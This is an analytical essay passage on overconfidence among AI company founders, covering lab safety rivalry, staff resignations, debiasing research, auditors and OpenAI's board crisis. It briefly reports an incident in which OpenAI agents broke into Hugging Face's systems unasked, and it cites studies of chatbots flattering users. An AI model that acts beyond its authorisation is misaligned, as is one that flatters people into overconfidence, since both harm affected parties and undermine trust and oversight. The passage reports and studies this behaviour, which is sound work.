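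Rivalry may also increase distrust, since Walker's experiments suggest that people see bias mainly in those they dislike. Founders who have just quarrelled with their former colleagues are poor judges of which side is more cautious.

Counting accidents is one way to test the premise. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei says Anthropic and others have had similar but less severe incidents. Benton thinks Anthropic's milder record is "partly a matter of luck".

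The arithmetic supports him. If companies A and B are equally active and equally careful, the first severe accident has a 50% chance of happening at either one. If A is twice as careful, the accident has a 67% chance of happening at B. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after an accident at B, put the chance that A is more careful at only 57%.

Forecasts would make a better test. Researchers could ask staff at each company how many serious incidents they expect in the next year, both there and at a named rival. If they expect two at their own company and six at the rival, and the true numbers are four and five, Moore and Healy's formula gives

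overplacement = (6 − 2) − (5 − 4) = 3 incidents

This would take several years and require an agreed definition of a serious incident. Companies would also have to report incidents honestly, because otherwise the least candid company would look safest.

Outsiders could instead compare how careful Anthropic and its rivals are. Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. He explains that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. One wouldn't expect a hubristic leader to ask outsiders to look for what he has left out. But the evaluators could compare the companies only if Anthropic's rivals let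 them in as well.

### What the builders say about the risk

The people running these companies have said for years that AI might be catastrophic. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some have also estimated probabilities, though often for different events.

| Date | Who | What might happen | Chance |
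|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | 10–25% |
| March 2024 | Musk, xAI | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |
| September 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| September 2026 | Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

Amodei's figures could include disasters that most people would survive, so they don't show that he considers extinction more likely than Musk does. Only Hubinger's figure has a deadline.

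Researchers outside the companies have given similar estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Typical answers from machine-learning researchers were a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance that this would happen because people lost control of it. The first outcome includes the second, so the second can't be more likely. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, which may explain the discrepancy.

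These statements make it hard to argue that the builders are simply overconfident about safety. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that people at AI companies are more worried the more senior they are. If self-belief misled the leaders, it did so by convincing them that they were the right people to take the risk.

### The resignations of 2026

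On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives tone this down in the press but express fear in private.

Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they were racing to get there first because "they believe no one else will act responsibly" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He was therefore attacking the second premise. He had seen both companies from the inside, though his time at Anthropic was short and his job was to make models more capable, not to make them safe.

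Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. A company spokesperson was more reassuring, telling reporters that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, as City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. OpenAI declined to comment. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

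They still disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought the situation might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to slow progress without halting it, first by letting evaluators into Anthropic, then through agreements among companies in democratic countries, and finally through agreements with authoritarian governments. Paddo complains that Amodei accepted the warning and then restated the argument that had led Coxon to leave. This describes the dispute fairly, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. Two people who agree that the risk is 15% can still disagree about whether a company lowers it by continuing to compete.

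David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems and fixing the problems that appeared. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

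Most start-ups that succeed do so by trial and error, which suits products whose failures do little harm. A company that makes a photo app can apologise for a failure and fix it. If each of 12 launches had a 10% chance of going badly wrong, there would be a 72% chance of at least one bad failure. Robinson worries that OpenAI's leaders will still be relying on their ability to fix things when a failure is too large to fix. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This reply answers a complaint that the safeguards are weak better than a complaint that OpenAI finds the weaknesses by accident.

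### Should the careful people leave?

On 8 October Bengio asked staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He argued that safety work there wasn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He noted that Altman and Amodei had given speeches much like his own at the United Nations Security Council the week before. In his, Altman said that "we have a choice in front of us", but Bengio didn't think the companies' leaders were behaving as if they had one.

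An employee who stays can use the founders' argument on a smaller scale, reasoning that somebody will do the job anyway, that a replacement would be less careful, and that they have more influence inside than outside. Bengio accepts part of this argument, granting that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. In his posts, he asked lab researchers whether they should really keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" (*Fortune*, 2026).

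The response to Coxon's posts gives some support to both leaving and staying. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, whereas a similar resignation from Anthropic in February had reached about one million people. Paddo attributes the difference to people still at the companies who confirmed what Coxon said. If that is right, Coxon's warning reached so many people because he left and Hubinger and Marks had stayed. But this is only one case, and the next employee's resignation may go unnoticed while a less careful person takes over her work.

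Bengio trusts his own judgement too. He founded and runs LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people, and he says he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. LawZero has no shareholders, and he says it isn't taking part in the race between AI companies, so its incentives are better. But OpenAI also began as a nonprofit that aimed to make AI safe, so good intentions and nonprofit status aren't enough to show that his confidence is justified.

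### Money and the love of the work

Money is a rival explanation. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned 0.01 per cent of Anthropic would have shares worth $200 million, which would be reason enough to want the company to continue even if she didn't have a high opinion of her own judgement.

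Critics have also suspected that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. That doesn't fit Coxon, who left two months before he would have received any of his shares and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Researchers with no shares in these companies are worried too, so money can't be the main source of the fear.

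A financial stake could make people too willing to believe that their own company is the careful one. Researchers could check this by asking AI experts with and without a financial stake to rank the companies on safety. If employees ranked their own company first and independent experts didn't, the cause could be money or loyalty. Comparing employees whose shares had paid out with new employees who had no shares would help separate the two.

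Money explains OpenAI's beginnings less well. Its founders chose a nonprofit in 2015, although Altman's first email already promised good pay. By 2017 they and Musk were discussing a for-profit structure. People can also have a strong motive to continue their work without expecting to get rich. Bengio says he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He is relying on his memory of his own motives, but he has little reason to invent something so unflattering.

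### Is competition enough to explain it?

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy. Everyone seems to think the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because whoever worries least would then take the lead. Marks gives the same two reasons why companies keep going, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

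Fear of competitors isn't fully separate from self-belief. In a simple example, two companies can each race or slow down, and one cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. The table gives invented chances of catastrophe as that company sees them.

| What the companies do | If the rival is equally careful | If the rival is much less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 25% |
| It slows down, the rival races | 15% | 30% |
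| Both slow down | 5% | 10% |

A company that wants safety should slow down, even on its own, if its rival is equally careful, because it doesn't matter much who wins and a slower race is safer. It should keep racing only if the rival is much less careful. For a company that wants money, competition alone is a reason to race, whatever it thinks of its rivals.

Now suppose the companies are equally careful, but each believes the other is much less careful. Both will race, and the risk will be 20%, although either one alone could have cut it to 15%. Neither is greedy, and each is right that the other will keep going, so their only mistake is overplacement.

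Both columns also show that the company should want everyone to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). Anthropic also warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

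*Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter limits, points out that Anthropic asked only for the option of slowing down. A company gives up little by making a conditional promise like this while nobody can verify that rivals have slowed. But a company that only wanted money would have less reason to help build a verification system, since a working one would make its promise expensive to keep. How much Anthropic contributes to such a system would therefore be better evidence of its motives than the promise.

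Some recent behaviour fits the trap well, with people wanting to slow down but unable to do so alone. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. People who wanted to look cautious while they kept going might also behave this way.

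The founders may also have been right. If Google or a less careful company would have built the same systems just as quickly, then OpenAI and Anthropic added some safety research and public warnings and did little harm. Nobody can know how AI would have developed since 2015 without them. But the founders' argument is weakest on speed, because OpenAI did so much to start the commercial race that its founders now say is too fast.

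### Are the pessimists the overconfident ones?

Others think the people warning of doom trust themselves too much. In a blog post about Coxon's resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, in which AI rapidly builds better versions of itself. The timing was badly wrong. Amodei says AI began helping to build better versions of itself only around the summer of 2026, and that the process is still just starting.

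A failed prediction by one engineer doesn't count for much against Hubinger, who allowed up to a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade. The charge of overprecision fits people such as Yudkowsky better, because they are almost sure of extinction. It can also apply to sceptics. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Amodei wanted to go at full speed. By mid-September Amodei was calling for a slower pace and two companies had paused some of their training. No general slowdown had followed, so Giansiracusa may yet be right that there won't be one, but he should have put the chance above zero.

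Exaggerated fear could also have helped start the race. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Some readers of Yudkowsky's warnings concluded that such AI must be immensely powerful and that the right people should build it first.

By the founders' own arithmetic, someone who overestimates the danger of AI may also overestimate how much the world needs her company. In the first example, a more careful company cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17.5% by joining the race. If both companies' risks were really a tenth as large, joining would cut the total from 2% to 1.75%, a much smaller benefit to weigh against the harm of a faster race.

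Pessimists can also do harm by delaying AI, as Amodei knows. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths. By Gowers's calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about eight million lives. On these numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.075 points. Whether someone puts the total risk at 1% or 50%, her support for the delay should therefore depend on how much she thinks it would lower that risk. At 1%, removing a tenth of the risk would be enough to justify the delay.

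## What keeps confident people in check?

Practice with scored forecasts improves people's calibration, at least on the kind of question they practise. There is much less evidence that training makes people doubt their own company or life's work when they should. Other people can provide that check, but only if the confident person can't easily ignore or replace them.

### Training forecasters

The best evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of 199 political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly chose some of them for about 45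 minutes of training in how to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

They graded every forecast with a Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = 2 × (1 − the probability given to what actually happened)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores for forecasts made in the middle of the period when a question was open.

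| Forecasters | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, first year | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In teams, first year | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Alone, second year | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams, second year | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training reduced the error by about a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36, and working in a team reduced it by nearly a fifth. The improvement from training is like giving the right answer a 58% chance instead of 55%, which is small but good for 45 minutes of training.

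The researchers also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, which scored 0.19 in the second year. These "superforecasters" made nearly eight forecasts per question, while people in ordinary teams made fewer than two, so some of their advantage probably came from effort. Forecasters in every group were still somewhat overconfident, though those with training were less so. When people said early on that they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time.

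### Games and classes

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a detective game lasting about an hour or a 30-minute video could reduce people's biases. Only the game gave people feedback on their own mistakes. Players' bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, fell by 0.98 standard deviations straight after the game and was still 0.89 below its starting point two months later. The video's effect was about half as large. The game also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, but about half of that improvement was gone after two months. The study had no untrained comparison group and didn't measure overconfidence.

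People may also learn to admit to bias without becoming less biased. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave 40 minutes of training to 71 analysts who assess national risks for a European government, and to 118 students. On average, confirmation bias fell, and so did the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. But confirmation bias fell no more in people whose blind spot shrank a lot than in people whose blind spot hardly changed.

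*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) used a harder test, which was whether training changes a decision when nobody mentions bias. Business students in Paris played the same detective game. In an apparently unrelated class, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case was a disguised version of the *Challenger* launch, and students who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of those who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had.

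The students picked their own training dates, so more careful people may have signed up earlier. But the difference was at least as large among students who trained within a few days of the case, before or after it. Trained students were also slightly less confident in their decisions, though most of them still sent the car out.

Longer practice may work better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a semester-long class that drilled students in a few simple rules, including one to ignore time and money already spent. Students rated past spending of time or money as a reason to carry on, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong one). The class's average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while students in other philosophy classes stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, the averages were 1.9 for the trained students and 4.2 for the others, though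 only 28 of the 113 trained students answered, and they had chosen to take the class. A founder who had learned this rule and could tell that her product was failing might abandon it sooner.

### Arguing against yourself

A much quicker remedy is to think of reasons you might be wrong. In the second experiment in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 200 people chose answers to general-knowledge questions and then wrote a reason for their answer, a reason against it, or both. Only the people who wrote just a reason against their answer became clearly better calibrated. Writing a reason in favour made no difference, perhaps because people already think of such reasons without being asked.

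*Known Unknowns* (2015) suggests listing what you don't know before saying how sure you are. This reduced overconfidence on trivia questions more than considering the alternative answer did. Overprecision may be harder to reduce when people give ranges. The decision analyst von Winterfeldt tried several ways of getting people to widen their ranges, including asking them to imagine how the true value could fall outside, and found only small improvements.

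A *premortem* applies the same idea to a plan. Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has failed badly, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the original study found only that people listed about 30% more reasons, and that nobody had checked whether the reasons were any good.

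Later studies give the method some support. When 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's weaknesses did. But confidence also recovered the most after a premortem, once the students had thought of solutions, which is reasonable if the solutions would work, but they may not. In another experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers reviewed a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Independent judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that only brainstormed.

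Premortems look less useful when people apply them to their own performance. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people. Some imagined failing at things like predicting basketball results or meeting a health goal, while others imagined succeeding, did a neutral exercise or did none. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame the failure on bad luck and other things outside their control. They did no more than the other participants to improve their chances. A founder could therefore estimate her odds better after a premortem without learning more about her own faults.

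### From quizzes to your own work

Koriat and colleagues describe an earlier programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and saw how well calibrated they had been. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it didn't carry over to questions with different content. People may simply have learned to say 80% where they used to say 90%.

Lawyers are a better test because they forecast their own cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name the least they would count as a win in a coming trial and to estimate their chance of getting it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Some lawyers first listed reasons they might fail, much as Koriat's participants had, but this didn't improve their calibration.

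Lawyers and founders both have to sound confident to attract clients or investors, and both are committed to one side. A lawyer preparing for trial has presumably already thought of the obvious reasons she might lose, so writing them down adds little. She also finds out within months whether she was right. Founders often wait longer, and even the Utah founders who saw their forecasting errors every month stayed overconfident.

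In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for studies of bias-reduction training that had followed people for at least two weeks or tested them in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found 12, only one of which tested real behaviour outside the training, and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that such training helps people make better decisions in real life. CFAR's follow-up found no clear change in calibration a year after its workshops, so it doesn't alter that conclusion.

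### Asking an AI

A chatbot could criticise a plan at any hour without the risk of being fired that an employee might face, but companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and users like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better.

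In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. The agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views. They also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence, which looks like overplacement. The challenging chatbots made people less certain. People still preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, while they saw the challenging ones as biased, much as Walker's participants saw bias in people they disliked.

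People may overrate how well they did on a task even when AI helped them do it. *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 246 people were given 20 reasoning problems from the American law school entrance test and allowed to use ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately.

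METR found a similar error among 16 experienced programmers in 2025. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Today's models are far better and may well save such programmers time, but the result shows how badly skilled people can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work after using it for weeks.

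In a *Harvard Business Review* study by Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025), more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to one another. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who talked to colleagues. One share price over one month is a tiny test, since the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if the price had jumped.

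There is also good evidence that AI advice can improve forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people forecasting questions along with an AI assistant. Two versions of a strong model improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with a weaker model, even though the researchers had told one of the two to be overconfident. A founder can ask a model to criticise her plan, but she has to want the criticism, and she can change the instructions or switch models if she dislikes the answer.

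### Partners, testers and dissenters

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) divides remedies for bias into those that change the thinker and those that change her environment. The second kind can work even on someone who doesn't know she is overconfident.

A co-founder is the closest check on a founder's confidence. The Austrian sole founders were more overconfident than those with partners, though mostly because they got fewer answers right. It isn't clear that partners make companies do better. In *Sole Survivors*, Greenberg and Mollick (2018) found that among companies that had raised money on Kickstarter, those with one founder lasted longer than those with teams. Partners may quarrel as well as correct each other, and a founder can choose a partner who shares her blind spots.

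The reliability of outside testing depends heavily on who pays the tester. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in should therefore mean more if Anthropic can't choose or dismiss them.

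Employees often see problems before any tester does, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. OceanGate fired its director of marine operations after he listed the *Titan*'s faults. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lasting promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report certain catastrophic risks, though managers may still ignore the reports.

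### OpenAI's board

A board of directors can go further and remove the boss. Many founders avoid this by keeping shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Sam Altman accepted that possibility at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to humanity, not to investors. "The board can fire me," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. "I think that's important."

On 17 November that year, four of the six directors did fire him. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to both men and to any employees who followed them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed their letter and said he regretted his part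 in the firing. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

Helen Toner, one of those three, said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying. She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman gave them inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that he tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but said that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that the board had rushed the process.

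OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board fired him because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety or finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers but had given Altman no chance to answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman said he should have handled his dispute with Toner with more "grace and care". In their letter, the employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI.

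These accounts are partly compatible, since a chief executive can mislead a board that then handles his dismissal badly. Outsiders can't fully judge between them, because OpenAI never released the whole investigation. The employees weren't neutral, because many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale at risk. But they also had little reason to support directors who wouldn't explain the firing.

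Board members can be overconfident too. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed people who would run the company without him, and they seem to have been too sure of finding them. They had discussed removing him for several weeks but still relied partly on second-hand evidence. If they had first questioned him, checked the accusations with more people and prepared a detailed public explanation, they might have kept more of the staff, or discovered that they were wrong.

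### What each check asks of the person

All of these remedies ask something of the person they are meant to restrain, and each gives her some way to escape.

| Remedy | What she has to do | How she can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Write down predictions and accept the score | Leave out the questions that matter most |
| Premortem | Imagine that her plan has failed | Blame the failure on bad luck |
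| AI advice | Ask for criticism | Choose a model that agrees with her |
| Co-founder | Share power | Pick somebody who thinks as she does |
| Outside tests | Give testers access | Choose and pay the testers |
| Protected dissent | Leave critics in their jobs | Ignore them |
| Board | Accept that it can dismiss her | Keep most of the votes, or the loyalty of staff and investors |

The first three checks require a founder to doubt herself when she feels sure, and they may help least the people who need them most. In the study by Scopelliti and colleagues, the people who thought they were least biased also moved least towards other people's advice. A founder can agree to be limited by a board or an independent tester years earlier, when she still needs investors' money or has less to lose. A law applies whether or not she agrees, but regulators can also be wrong, and they may know much less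 about the technology than she does.

Confident people may still accept help. When the business school in Paris offered its free training in decision-making, all but two of 318 students volunteered. But the training took less than two hours, and students could ignore what they learned. A founder who lets a board or a regulator stop her may have to give up a product she has spent ten years building, even though she is still convinced it is safe.
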